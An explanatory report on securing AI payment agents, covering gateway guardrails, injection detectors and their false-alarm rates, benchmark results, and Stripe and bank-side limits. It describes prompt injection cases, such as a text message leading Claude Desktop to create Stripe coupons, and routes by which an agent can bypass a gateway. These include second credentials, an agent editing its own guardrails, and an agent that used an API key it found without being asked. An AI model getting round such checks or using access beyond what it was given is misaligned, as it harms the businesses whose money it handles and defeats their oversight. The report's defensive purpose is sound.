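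| `fetch_stripe_resources` | A single customer, payment, charge, invoice or subscription, by its ID | None listed |
| `search_stripe_resources` | Customers, payments, charges, invoices or subscriptions that match a query | None listed |
| `list_invoices`, `list_subscriptions`, `list_disputes` | Billing records and disputes | None listed |

An agent that receives a customer list without email addresses presumably still receives the customers' IDs. It could call `fetch_stripe_resources` with an ID and get the full record, including the email address, unless a general filter also covers that tool. Two request rules restrict what the agent may search for, but no Stripe-specific rule edits the search results. Tools that change something in Stripe also return data, because Stripe normally replies with the record it has just created or updated.

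An administrator can close much of this gap by applying the general email and phone filters to the whole connector, but names, postal addresses and purchase details would still get through. Civic's "Retain Fields" transform could remove those by keeping only the fields an administrator selects. A refund agent might need little more than the payment's ID, amount, currency, status and date. Retaining a short list is safer than removing known sensitive fields, because any field Stripe adds later would stay hidden until someone approved it.

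The payment status filter has no general equivalent, since an unapproved status isn't personal data. It also only hides payments from a list. If a customer's email contains the ID of a hidden payment, the agent could still try to refund it. A deployer that wants to forbid refunds on certain payments needs a request rule that looks up the payment's status.

### When the agent needs the hidden field

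Redacting a value does little harm if the service has already used it. In the hoverboard example, the agent asks Stripe for customers with a particular email address, and Stripe does the matching, so the agent doesn't need to see the address again. But suppose the customer writes from a new address and the agent searches by name. If Stripe returns two customers called Daniel Reyes with their email addresses redacted, the agent may have no good way to choose between them. It should stop and ask, but it might refund the wrong person.

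The supplier spreadsheet is a harder case, because redacting account numbers would disable the check most likely to prevent the loss. Suppose the company asks its agent to compare the bank account on each invoice with the one on file, which would catch the false invoice from Harlow Packaging. If a filter redacts account numbers from both the email and the supplier records, the agent receives `[REDACTED]` twice and might report a match.

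The company could make the comparison in ordinary code and give the agent only the result. Or a filter could replace each distinct account number with its own placeholder, so the agent could tell whether two numbers match without seeing either. Civic's examples use the same marker for every value, and Poehnelt's code uses a label for the type of data, so the agent couldn't tell from either whether two numbers match. The separate sheet of bank details suggested earlier also avoids most of the conflict.

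### How injection detectors work

Civic says its general injection filter removes "prompt injection patterns" from tool replies but doesn't explain how the filter recognises them. Other products use two main methods.

A pattern detector looks for words and phrases that often appear in attacks. LiteLLM's documentation shows one blocking a tool description because two suspicious phrases appeared together. Such a rule runs quickly, and an administrator can see why it fired. However, it can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate email that uses the same words, and it may miss an attack that is worded differently.

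A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or ordinary text. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences, describes three such classifiers: PromptGuard, PIGuard and one from ProtectAI. All three build on DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than those that run agents. A classifier typically scores a piece of text, and the deployer or vendor sets the score above which the text counts as an attack. Google's Model Armor reports a confidence level with its verdict.

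Both methods leave the deployer uncertain whether a text is an attack. A pattern match makes an attack more likely but doesn't prove one. A classifier's score depends on how closely the text resembles its training examples, and a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that nine in ten such texts are hostile.

Payments pose a deeper problem because legitimate documents also contain instructions. An invoice, for example, specifies an amount and the account to pay. *AutoDojo* classifies 11 of the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo as leaving parameters open, meaning the agent has to find details such as the payee or the amount. The detector would have to determine whether the sender has the right to set those details, which is often impossible from the text alone. The Harlow invoice would probably pass any injection detector because it reads like any other invoice.

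The deployer also has to choose what happens when the filter flags something. Poehnelt's code withholds the entire email and returns an error, whereas Civic removes the suspicious text and passes on the rest. Civic's approach keeps more of the customer's message, but if the detector recognises only part of an attack, the rest could reach the agent. For an agent that can issue refunds, withholding the message and sending it to a person seems the better default, provided there aren't too many false alarms.

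### A text message that created Stripe coupons

A July 2025 demonstration illustrates where an injection filter has to sit. According to AI Era's *Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack*, a secondary account, three researchers from General Analysis showed that a stranger's text message could make Anthropic's Claude Desktop create unlimited Stripe coupons without a confirmation prompt. The weakness was in an open-source connector for Apple's iMessage, which didn't properly validate incoming messages. The CyberWire's podcast episode *The FAIK Files 8.15.25* (2025) discussed the case the following month.

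The hostile text arrived through iMessage, and the damage occurred in Stripe. A response filter on the Stripe connector would have found no hostile text to remove, because the coupon tool returned only Stripe's record of the new coupon. A filter on the messaging connector might have stopped the attack if it had recognised the text. Civic's role-based block on coupons wouldn't have helped if the assistant was running with the business owner's permissions. Civic's coupon caps limit the size of each coupon but not how many can be created.

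A deployer should therefore put injection filters on every connector that brings in text from outsiders, including email, messages, web pages and shared documents. Stripe needs a filter too, because its records contain names and other text that customers enter.

### A thousand false alarms for 19 attacks

Most of what a seemingly accurate detector flags can still be harmless, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent receives 100,000 tool results, of which 20 are hostile, and the detector catches 95% of the hostile results and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 19 hostile results and about 1,000 harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, since the vendor pages discussed here don't publish such rates.

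| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hostile results | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Honest results | about 1,000 | about 98,980 | 99,980 |

The share of flagged results that are hostile is

19 ÷ (19 + 1,000) ≈ 1.9%.

Reviewing every alarm at two minutes each takes about 34 hours and finds 19 attacks. If nobody reviews the alarms, the gateway removes text from about 1,000 legitimate results or withholds them. Some of those results would contain requests from customers for money they're owed. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate result in 5,000.

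Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. A higher threshold might catch 80% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.1% of honest results. It would then miss 4 of the 20 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. Whether that's better depends on how much a missed attack costs. If caps on refunds hold the loss from one attack to a few hundred dollars, a deployer may well accept four misses to avoid 900 false alarms. Without such limits, the loss from even one missed attack could be unacceptable.

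The calculation also assumes a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can change the text after a failed attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past defences against prompt injection by adapting to them. A 95% catch rate on known attacks is therefore closer to a best case than to a prediction of how a filter will perform in use.

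### Results from simulated banks

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Progent performed well, includes a simulated bank. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code inspects the simulated environment after each run to check, for example, whether money has moved. This is a much better test than asking another language model whether the agent behaved well. The banking part has 16 user tasks and 9 planted instructions, giving 144 combinations.

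*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows how much a detector can reduce the useful work an agent completes. Under attack, an agent using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed about 78% of banking tasks without a defence and 34% with an injection detector. Repeating the user's request after each tool result gave 81%, and marking untrusted text gave 82%.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* points out a flaw in the benchmark. Some planted instructions overwrite information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill, so no agent could complete the task. That lowers every score, but it doesn't explain the fall from 78% to 34%. In some cases, the detector may have correctly caught an attack but discarded the legitimate part of the result with it, which would still leave the customer's bill unpaid. These figures measure completed tasks, not attacks stopped, so they don't show that the simpler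 defences are safer.

A very low attack success rate can also be misleading if the agent does little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in the reported trials with its default prompt. But in sample runs, the researchers found that the agent often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. They then told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification, so that this caution wouldn't hide its vulnerability. A company that tells its refund agent to work through the night without asking questions creates much the same condition, so it shouldn't rely on the result from the default prompt.

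A filter's measured performance also depends on how a successful attack is defined. AgentDojo's strict measure counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal with the required arguments. *Render Before Reading* also reports a relaxed measure that includes attempts with wrong or incomplete arguments. The relaxed measure is a better guide to risk for payments, because if an attacker asks for $5,000 and the agent tries to send $500, the strict measure may count that as a successful defence.

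Later benchmarks are closer to commercial work. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo that adds a shopping setting with product reviews and invoices, and tests the detectors PIGuard and PromptGuard2. *FinVault* (2026) argues that financial agents lacked a dedicated end-to-end security benchmark, and aims to provide one in which agents carry out actions.

*FraudBench* (2026) tests an agent in a simulated bank with rules on identity, authorisation, disputes, cards and payments. Whether an action is safe can depend on what happened earlier in a long conversation, which injection detectors largely miss. A fraudster might make several requests that each look reasonable but are harmful as a sequence. A filter that checks one tool result at a time can't detect that pattern, even if it catches every injection.

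An attack can change what a shopping agent buys without interfering with the payment. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptography to show that a payment was authorised. Planted text changed the agent's ranking of products in every trial, and direct attacks exposed data from another account in 20% of trials. The cryptography worked as intended throughout. This was one prototype built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, so the 100% figure doesn't carry over to current products. But any financial agent could correctly execute a payment that it should not have chosen.

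### What filters add to current models

The newest models follow planted instructions much less often than those of a year ago. One widely used test comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, with contributors from Gray Swan, several AI companies and two government institutes. Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios, in which attackers try to cause irreversible harm such as unintended financial transactions. Anthropic reports that on this benchmark an attacker succeeded against its Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

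Anthropic ran the comparison and has an interest in the result, though it tested its own models without added safeguards. Still, the tenfold difference between two leading models suggests that a deployer may gain more by changing the model than by adding a filter.

Anthropic also measured how much protection its safeguards add. Its prompt injection probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, so they are the closest published equivalent to a response filter. Its "auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on.

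| Model and task | Added safeguard | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 5, coding | Probes | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Probes | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, computer use | Probes | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | Probes | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Opus 5, browser use | Auto mode | 3.70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, browser use | Auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% |

In these tests, the probes alone removed between about 30% and 70% of successful attempts. This is useful but far from the near-complete protection in the browser results, where a second check examined the agent's outgoing actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the 0% figure, which applies only with auto mode on. A deployer that buys only a response filter shouldn't expect the level of protection in the browser results.

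The probes also helped less against a persistent attacker in one computer-use test. Given 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 at least once in seven scenarios without probes and in eight with them. The difference is probably noise, but there is no sign that the probes protected the model against that many attempts. In coding, however, the probes reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack on Opus 5 from 13 of 40 to 4.

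Some filters stop far more attacks than others. In Anthropic's earlier tests of its Chrome extension, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A buyer who knew only that the product had safeguards couldn't have known whether to expect 7.6% or 1.4%. Gateway vendors would help their customers by publishing the same comparison, along with the false alarm rate. Anthropic's injection results for Opus 5 don't include that rate, so they don't show whether the filter would be practical on 100,000 tool results.

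Other developers' results are hard to compare. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 has a single section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks against connectors. Connectors are the right thing to test for a financial agent, but known attacks are the easiest to defend against.

The results also vary with how the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, but that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. A vendor's coding result is therefore weak evidence about an agent that processes invoices, even if both use the same model.

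Newer models continue to get better at resisting injection, with exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. A business that handles thousands of refund emails may choose a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface. An agent that calls Stripe through a connector doesn't need a graphical interface, so a deployer can avoid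 much of that weakness by not giving it one.

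## When actions do not pass through the guardrail, or the guardrail breaks

Civic's refund cap limits only the refunds that pass through Civic's gateway. Civic describes the route as "Agent → Civic → Tool", with the agent never contacting Gmail or a database directly. If every action takes this route, the deployer has complete mediation, the first of Anderson's requirements. Civic can't guarantee that, because the deployer decides what else the agent can reach.

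### What the gateway doesn't see

Civic acknowledges in its *Customer Product Specific Terms* (2026), last updated on 4 August, that its platform works only on MCP traffic. Civic doesn't see or control an agent's file access, shell commands (instructions to the operating system), browser automation, or anything else that doesn't pass through its gateway. Any gateway has this limit, because it can't check a request it never receives. The terms also disclaim any knowledge of which tools an agent invokes within an authorised service, which conflicts with Civic's promise in its documentation to log every tool name.

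*Governed MCP* (2026) makes the best case for checking at this point anyway. Before MCP, each agent framework had its own way of calling tools, so a company needed a separate check for each. MCP calls use the same method whichever framework makes them, so one gateway can check them all, and a company could keep its refund cap when it replaces its agent software.

That argument covers only the MCP calls that go to the gateway. An agent can connect to several MCP servers at once, so it might have both Civic's Stripe connector and Stripe's own server. *Governed MCP* proposes moving the gateway into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Civic's hosted gateway does not run in the kernel of the deployer's machine.

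Some traffic can also go unchecked inside a gateway. API7 warns that AISIX applies no guardrails to its file upload and download routes, whatever the administrator has configured, so an invoice sent through them is not checked. More vendors should publish exclusions this plainly, because an administrator who turns on every guardrail would otherwise assume they cover files.

### A second credential for the same account

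Stripe accepts a request if its credential is valid and has the necessary permission. It cannot detect whether Civic checked the request first. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes the general problem that a service behind an MCP server authorises requests based only on the server's identity and cannot determine which agent made a request or why.

An agent with a second Stripe credential can therefore issue a refund that Civic never checks against its rules. The credential might be an API key in a configuration file, a connection to another MCP server, or a browser session that an employee left open.

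| How the agent requests a refund | Does Civic's refund cap apply? |
|---|---|
| Through Civic's Stripe connector | Yes |
| Through Stripe's own MCP server | No |
| From a script that uses a Stripe key | No |
| In a browser logged in to Stripe's Dashboard | No |

Stripe's own limits still apply to all four.

An agent can bypass the guardrail without an attacker's involvement. Civic recounts an example from Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw agent. He sent his agent a voice note before he had given it speech recognition. The agent found an OpenAI key on his machine and, without being told to, used it to have the note transcribed. Steinberger got a useful answer, but a refund agent might use a Stripe key in the same way after Civic blocks its first request.

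Spreadsheets are harder to isolate because more people and programs can edit them. A rule on the Google Sheets connector doesn't restrict a colleague's script or another application with access to the same file. Another Civic connector may also reach the file. Civic's *Block & Restrict* includes the Google Drive tools that delete files in its list of tools to restrict. A company that protected every cell in its payment sheet but didn't restrict those tools could still lose the sheet.

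Before relying on the cap, a deployer should list every credential that can issue a refund, especially old ones, and check which the agent could reach. If staff connected the agent to Stripe before they bought Civic, the original key may still be in a configuration file, and it will work until someone revokes it. The deployer can also let the agent connect only to the gateway, the model and whatever else the job requires. A refund agent rarely needs a shell or a browser, so removing both has little effect on its work, though the same restrictions would make a general office assistant much less useful.

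Most commercial software doesn't meet the demanding standard of complete mediation. The US government's catalogue of security controls includes a reference monitor that is "tamperproof, always invoked" and small enough to test, but the control isn't part of the low, moderate or high baseline, according to CSF Tools' *AC-25*. A gateway that doesn't meet the standard can still be worth buying, provided the deployer doesn't treat its refund cap as the maximum possible loss.

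### Who can change the rules

Anderson's second requirement is that nobody the check restrains can tamper with it. Civic protects against tampering mainly through toolkit locking and a separate control interface.

A deployer locks a toolkit by adding a profile name to the gateway address that the agent uses. According to Civic's *Prompt Injection*, the agent then can't switch to another toolkit, use tools outside its own, or change its guardrails. Civic warns on the same page that an agent may remove its own safety constraints if its toolkit isn't locked. Elsewhere, Civic claims without qualification that agents "cannot read or modify their own guardrails". Deployers should assume this is true only of agents with locked toolkits, and should lock the toolkit of every agent that handles money.

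The lock is part of the address, and it is unclear from the page whether Civic also ties it to the agent's credential. If the address alone determines the lock, any program that can edit the agent's configuration might be able to weaken the lock. The deployer should ask Civic about this and keep the configuration where the agent can't edit it.

Administrators configure rules, read logs and revoke access in Civic Chat, a separate interface that Civic says production agents can't call. Civic's *Revocation and Kill Switch* explains that a compromised agent could otherwise remove its own guardrails, cut off another agent, or stop a person from revoking its access. This is a sound design, and much better than putting the agent's tools and the controls over them behind the same credential.

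However, Civic warns in its terms that an agent with browser automation or terminal access might use an administrator's logged-in session to reach the interface and get past the platform's security controls. Customers therefore must not log in to Civic on a machine that runs such an agent. They have to configure toolkits and approve the agent's requests on another machine, or through a link sent to another device.

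Suppose the owner of a small shop runs a browser agent on her laptop, logs in to Civic there to adjust the refund cap, and leaves the page open. A hostile email could then lead the agent to open Civic and remove the cap. Civic might accept the request because it would come from the owner's own session. Any program that can operate her browser could change the rules in the same way.

The separation is easy to maintain for a refund agent on a dedicated server, but much harder for an assistant on an employee's laptop. Civic considers some agents low risk, including Claude Desktop in its default configuration, but leaves the customer to assess each one. The assessment can also go out of date, since a later update may give the agent a browser.

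Administrators can add and remove rules by chatting with an AI assistant, so instructions in a document the assistant reads could also change the rules. Civic requires account-management permission for such a change, which confirms whose account the assistant is using but not whether that person made the request. Administrators should change rules through an assistant that has no access to email or outside documents, then list the active rules to check the result.

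If an agent misbehaves, an administrator can block one tool, restrict several operations, disconnect a service or delete the whole toolkit. Civic calls this a kill switch and says it takes effect instantly. But the switch only blocks further calls through Civic. The agent keeps running, completed refunds are not reversed, and the service's permission for Civic stays in force until someone revokes it at the service. Civic also states in its terms that it can't detect a compromised agent, so a person has to notice the problem. Under the limits in the earlier example, each hour of delay could cost $2,000.

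### What happens when a check fails

A guardrail may depend on a detection service, a database or custom code, any of which can fail. When one does, the gateway either lets the call through unchecked (fails open) or stops it (fails closed).

Vendors choose different defaults for when a guardrail fails. API7 says AISIX fails closed, meaning it blocks a request if a guardrail doesn't run rather than releasing it unchecked. Diagrid's *MCP guardrails* says Catalyst also stops a tool call if the check returns an error or doesn't exist. MuleSoft, an integration software company, does the same in a filter for messages between agents. Mend, whose software adds checks to applications that call language models, lets the request continue by default. Check Point's *Setup Behavior Upon Failure* says its web firewall also lets requests through by default, to avoid interrupting traffic.

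| Product | Default when a check fails | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| API7's AISIX | Stops the request | Let it through |
| Diagrid's Catalyst | Stops the tool call | Write a check that never returns an error |
| MuleSoft's agent filter | Rejects the request; the time limit is 5 seconds unless changed | Let it through and log the failure |
| Mend | Continues and marks the check as failed | Raise an error |
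| Check Point's web firewall | Lets traffic through | Change the setting for each agent profile |
| Civic | Not specified in its guardrails overview | Not specified |

Civic's overview explains how to investigate a rule that doesn't trigger, but not what happens to a refund when the rule can't run. That omission is serious for a buyer who wants to protect payments. The overview also doesn't give a time limit for checks. Civic may well fail closed, but a deployer needs written confirmation that it does.

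A setting's name doesn't reliably tell a deployer what happens when a guardrail fails. Nokia's *Bypass modes*, which covers network equipment, uses "fail to open" for dropping traffic, though in security the term usually means letting it through. Cisco's *Fail modes* warns that its DefenseClaw software reads one older failure setting but doesn't enforce it when checking responses, so an administrator could select the safe value and get no protection from it. A deployer should therefore ask what happens to a $500 refund when the check times out, and confirm the answer in a test account.

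The same choice arises when API7's AISIX gateway can't parse a tool's result. The gateway withholds the result if at least one guardrail that reads results is set to fail closed. This keeps unchecked text from the model, but as with any blocked reply, the refund may already have gone through.

### Rules that stop matching

A rule can also stop protecting money without raising an error, and then the failure setting makes no difference. An example in Diagrid's documentation blocks refunds above $1,000. It looks for a tool called `refund_payment` and a parameter called `amount`, and treats a missing amount as zero.

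| Change | Result for a $5,000 refund |
|---|---|
| None | Blocked, because 5,000 exceeds 1,000 |
| The service renames the tool `create_refund` | Allowed, because the name doesn't match |
| The service renames the parameter `refund_amount` | Allowed, because the rule reads the amount as 0 |
| The agent omits the amount to request a full refund | Allowed, because the rule reads the amount as 0 |

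Catalyst would fail closed if this check crashed, but in the last three cases the check runs normally and returns the wrong result. Diagrid offers the code as an illustration, and a careful deployer would write a stricter check. Still, people often copy examples from documentation, and this one is short enough to look complete.

Civic's rules appear vulnerable to similar changes because they also have to match the right tool and the expected path in the data. If a connector made a change like Stripe's move to `stripe_api_write` before someone updated the rules, a cap on `create_refund` could remain in the settings but have no effect.

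The best protection is for the gateway to refuse any tool or parameter that the deployer hasn't approved. A renamed refund tool would then stop working, and staff would soon notice. If the gateway allows unknown tools, the renamed tool keeps issuing refunds without the cap, and staff may not notice until they check the bank balance.

A guardrail can also be in place without blocking anything. According to API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, a guardrail that isn't attached to any traffic is valid but inspects nothing. The dashboard labels it "Not attached", and the gateway logs one warning. A configuration file can also attach a guardrail to a server that doesn't exist, where it protects nothing. In monitor mode, the gateway records what it would have blocked but lets the call through. This helps measure false alarms before launch, but someone has to remember to turn on blocking afterwards.

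### The cost of stopping payments

Suppose an agent makes 50 legitimate refunds an hour and its guardrail fails for two hours. If the gateway fails closed, 100 customers wait. Issuing those refunds by hand, at five minutes each, would take staff a little over eight hours. Some delays have worse consequences than extra staff work, for instance if the agent misses a deadline to submit evidence in a payment dispute.

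If the gateway fails open, the 100 refunds go through on time, and probably almost all of them are correct. But the $200 cap no longer applies, so one bad call could refund a $5,000 payment in full, and an agent following a planted instruction could make many such calls. An attacker may also be able to choose when the cap disappears by causing the failure, perhaps by overloading the checking service. A business can estimate the cost of a delay fairly well, but it can't put a comparable limit on the loss from unchecked refunds.

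Failing closed is therefore the better default for calls that move money. Staff should have a way to issue urgent refunds outside the agent, or someone will be tempted to switch the guardrail off during a long outage.

Other calls may need a different policy. *Fail-closed behavior guide*, from a small open-source project, describes a system that refuses changes and high-risk actions when it can't record them in its audit log, but still evaluates low-risk reads as usual. A payments business could block new refunds but let its agent check the status of existing ones. Reading email is riskier when the injection filter is down, because an unchecked email can still influence the agent after the filter recovers. The agent should either stop reading outside text during the outage or start afresh, without that text, before it can make payments again.

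### Why attackers target gateways

A gateway holds credentials for many services, which makes it more valuable to an attacker than any single agent it protects. Attackers have compromised two comparable intermediaries since 2025. Reports of both incidents describe stolen data and credentials, not fraudulent payments.

The more recent attack was on LiteLLM, the gateway whose MCP guardrails were discussed earlier. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of its software on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code appeared designed to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then send them to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Both versions carried malicious code in the gateway program itself, where it runs with the gateway's own access, so a guardrail can't be expected to stop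 this kind of attack.

The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy without specifying a version. Every step of the release process shared one environment, so a compromised copy of Trivy could read the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. LiteLLM has since begun to separate those steps and replace the passwords with short-lived credentials.

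PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM was popular enough for many downloads to occur in that time. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports over 95 million downloads a month. At a steady rate, that is about 88,000 in 40 minutes, although many would have been automatic installations or older versions. *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* (The Record) reports that Mercor, a recruiting company that supplies AI developers, said it was one of thousands of firms affected. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

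Customers who used LiteLLM's hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-made package with fixed dependencies, were not affected. LiteLLM told the others to treat every credential on an affected system as compromised. For a payments business, that could include a Stripe key stored on the same machine, even if the gateway never used it.

The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 is a closer comparison for Civic, because Drift also stored credentials for its customers. Drift is an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, and many customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens.

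Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected (The Hacker News, 2025). *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys that might open other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

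The attackers had valid tokens, so they didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that customers had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, probably without realizing it. A deployer does the same when it gives Civic a Stripe credential. If someone stole that credential and could use it outside the gateway, Civic's refund cap wouldn't apply, and the possible loss would depend on what Stripe allowed the credential to do. This is a strong reason to give Civic a restricted key.

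Storing credentials with Civic may still be safer than leaving them on employees' laptops, where each agent might find and use them. Central storage makes a leak from any one agent less likely, but a breach of Civic could expose many customers and services at once. A deployer should keep its own list of the credentials it has given Civic and know how to revoke each one at Stripe, Google or whichever service issued it. It should also export its logs regularly, because Civic keeps them for only about 30 days, and the attackers in the Drift case were inside Salesloft's systems for months before they used the tokens.

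## Limits enforced by the payment service, the bank and the human approver

A restricted key is one of several limits that a deployer can set outside the gateway. Stripe, Google or a bank enforces such limits on its own systems, so they still apply when the gateway is missing, misconfigured or under an attacker's control.

### Restricted keys

A Stripe secret key allows any action in the account, including refunds and payouts. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes a safer kind of key, which starts with no permissions. The deployer sets access to each type of record to None, Read or Write. A refund agent needs little more than permission to read customer and payment records and create refunds. Stripe's *API permissions reference*, which matches each operation to a permission, is worth checking because one permission may cover more than the deployer expects.

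An agent with such a key can't create a coupon, even if a stranger's text message tells it to, and neither can a thief who steals the key from Civic. But these permissions don't limit amounts, so a key that can refund $5 can also refund $5,000.

A deployer can also use an access policy to limit a key to certain internet addresses. Stripe blocks and reports requests from anywhere else, according to its *API keys*. If Civic sends its calls from fixed addresses and will disclose them, the deployer can allow only those. Then an agent that found a copy of the key in an old configuration file couldn't use it to get around the gateway. The policy wouldn't stop an intruder who sends requests from Civic's own servers.

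Users with the right permissions can undo these restrictions in Stripe's Dashboard. Stripe's *User roles* describes a role whose holder can edit API keys, change bank account details and pay out the balance. An agent shouldn't have access to a browser where someone with that role is logged in, as with Civic's control interface.

### Stripe's approval rules

Stripe can also limit refunds by amount. Its *Set up two-party approvals* explains how an administrator picks an action, such as creating a refund, and adds conditions on the amount, who is acting, or the number of requests in a given period. Stripe then either blocks the action or holds it until a reviewer other than the requester approves it.

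A deployer can tag a restricted Stripe key as belonging to an agent. Stripe then applies default rules to refunds, payouts, cancelled subscriptions and several other actions made with that key. These rules do much of what Civic's refund cap does, and they include a condition on the number of requests, which Civic's listed rules lack. They apply to the action itself, so they don't depend on what a connector calls its refund tool.

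The rules have several gaps:

- Only one active rule can apply to an action. A deployer can't have one rule that holds refunds above $100 and another that blocks those above $1,000, although a single rule can combine conditions with "or".
- They don't cover coupons, invoices, prices or payment links.
- They can limit the number of refunds, but Stripe lists no condition for the total amount refunded in a day.
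- Stripe applies them automatically to keys with the agent tag. An older key without the tag may escape them, so the deployer should revoke any it finds.

Administrators can change or delete the default rules, but Stripe can also require approval for rule changes. A deployer with at least two administrators should turn on that requirement first.

Deployers should ask Civic whether its Stripe connector accepts an agent-tagged key. From December 2026, Stripe's own MCP server will reject API keys without the tag. A connector that calls Stripe's API directly might still use an untagged key after that date.

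An approval can also cause a duplicate refund. When an agent's refund request needs approval, Stripe returns an error and submits the request for review. If the reviewer approves it, Stripe makes the refund without another call from the agent. An agent that treats the error as an ordinary failure might send the request again, and a reviewer who approved both requests could refund the customer twice.

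When an agent uses Stripe's MCP server through a person's own login, that person must instead confirm the refund in the Dashboard within 24 hours and then tell the agent to retry. This protects against an agent acting without its user's knowledge, but it doesn't require a second person to approve the refund.

### Cards, transfers and small balances

An agent that buys things can use a card with its own limits. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes cards that a business can restrict by type of merchant, country and amount. If the business sets no limit, Stripe limits a new card to $500 a day. It also limits each authorisation to $10,000, but its support staff can remove either default limit.

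These card limits aren't exact. Stripe may take up to 30 seconds to add a purchase to the running total, so an agent that spends $50 every three seconds could spend about another $500 before the total is updated. Merchants can also add tips and fees after a purchase is authorised. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of a $75 authorisation that a merchant settles at $92.

For one-off purchases, Stripe offers single-use cards. A business can also have its own server approve each purchase. By default, the server has two seconds to reply before Stripe applies the card's default rules, so those rules should be strict enough to keep the card safe when the server is down. *Agent cards*, from the financial company Mercury, describes a similar card that lets the account holder set how much the agent can spend.

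For transfers, the most useful control is to separate paying from adding payees. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* lists different permissions for the tool that sends money and the tool that sets up a recipient, so a company could let its agent pay existing suppliers but not add new ones. That should have stopped the false Harlow Packaging invoice, as long as the payment tool accepts only recipients already on file. By default, a person also has to approve any action that moves real money. Both tools are still in public preview.

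The simplest limit is a separate bank account with a small balance. If the account holds $5,000 and has no overdraft or automatic top-up, the agent can't lose more than $5,000 from it, whatever form an attack takes. But if finance staff top up the account every morning without checking the previous day's payments, the company could lose $5,000 a day.

A low Stripe balance doesn't cap the loss from refunds. Stripe's guidance on adding funds says that refunds first use the payments balance and then any money set aside for refunds and disputes, after which the payments balance might go negative. Stripe's *Fix the negative balance on your account* adds that Stripe may withdraw the shortfall from the business's bank account within two business days.

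Other processors may handle this differently. Checkout.com's *Balance checks for refunds* announces a check that declines a refund if the business doesn't have enough money in its account. According to the company's *Configure account rules*, a business can also require approval for refunds above a threshold.

### Signed mandates and limited payment tokens

Some newer payment protocols attach limits to an individual purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are permissions the user signs cryptographically. In the original design, a cart mandate covers particular items at a particular price. An intent mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent will make later, without the user present. Neither the agent nor a gateway can alter the terms without invalidating the signature.

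The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, gives the seller a limited payment token instead of the buyer's card details. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that the credentials in its Link wallet can be restricted by amount, currency and merchant. At launch, a person had to review every request before the agent received a credential. Visa and Mastercard have their own tokens for agents, and Stripe lists these among the credentials an agent can use with a Stripe-issued card.

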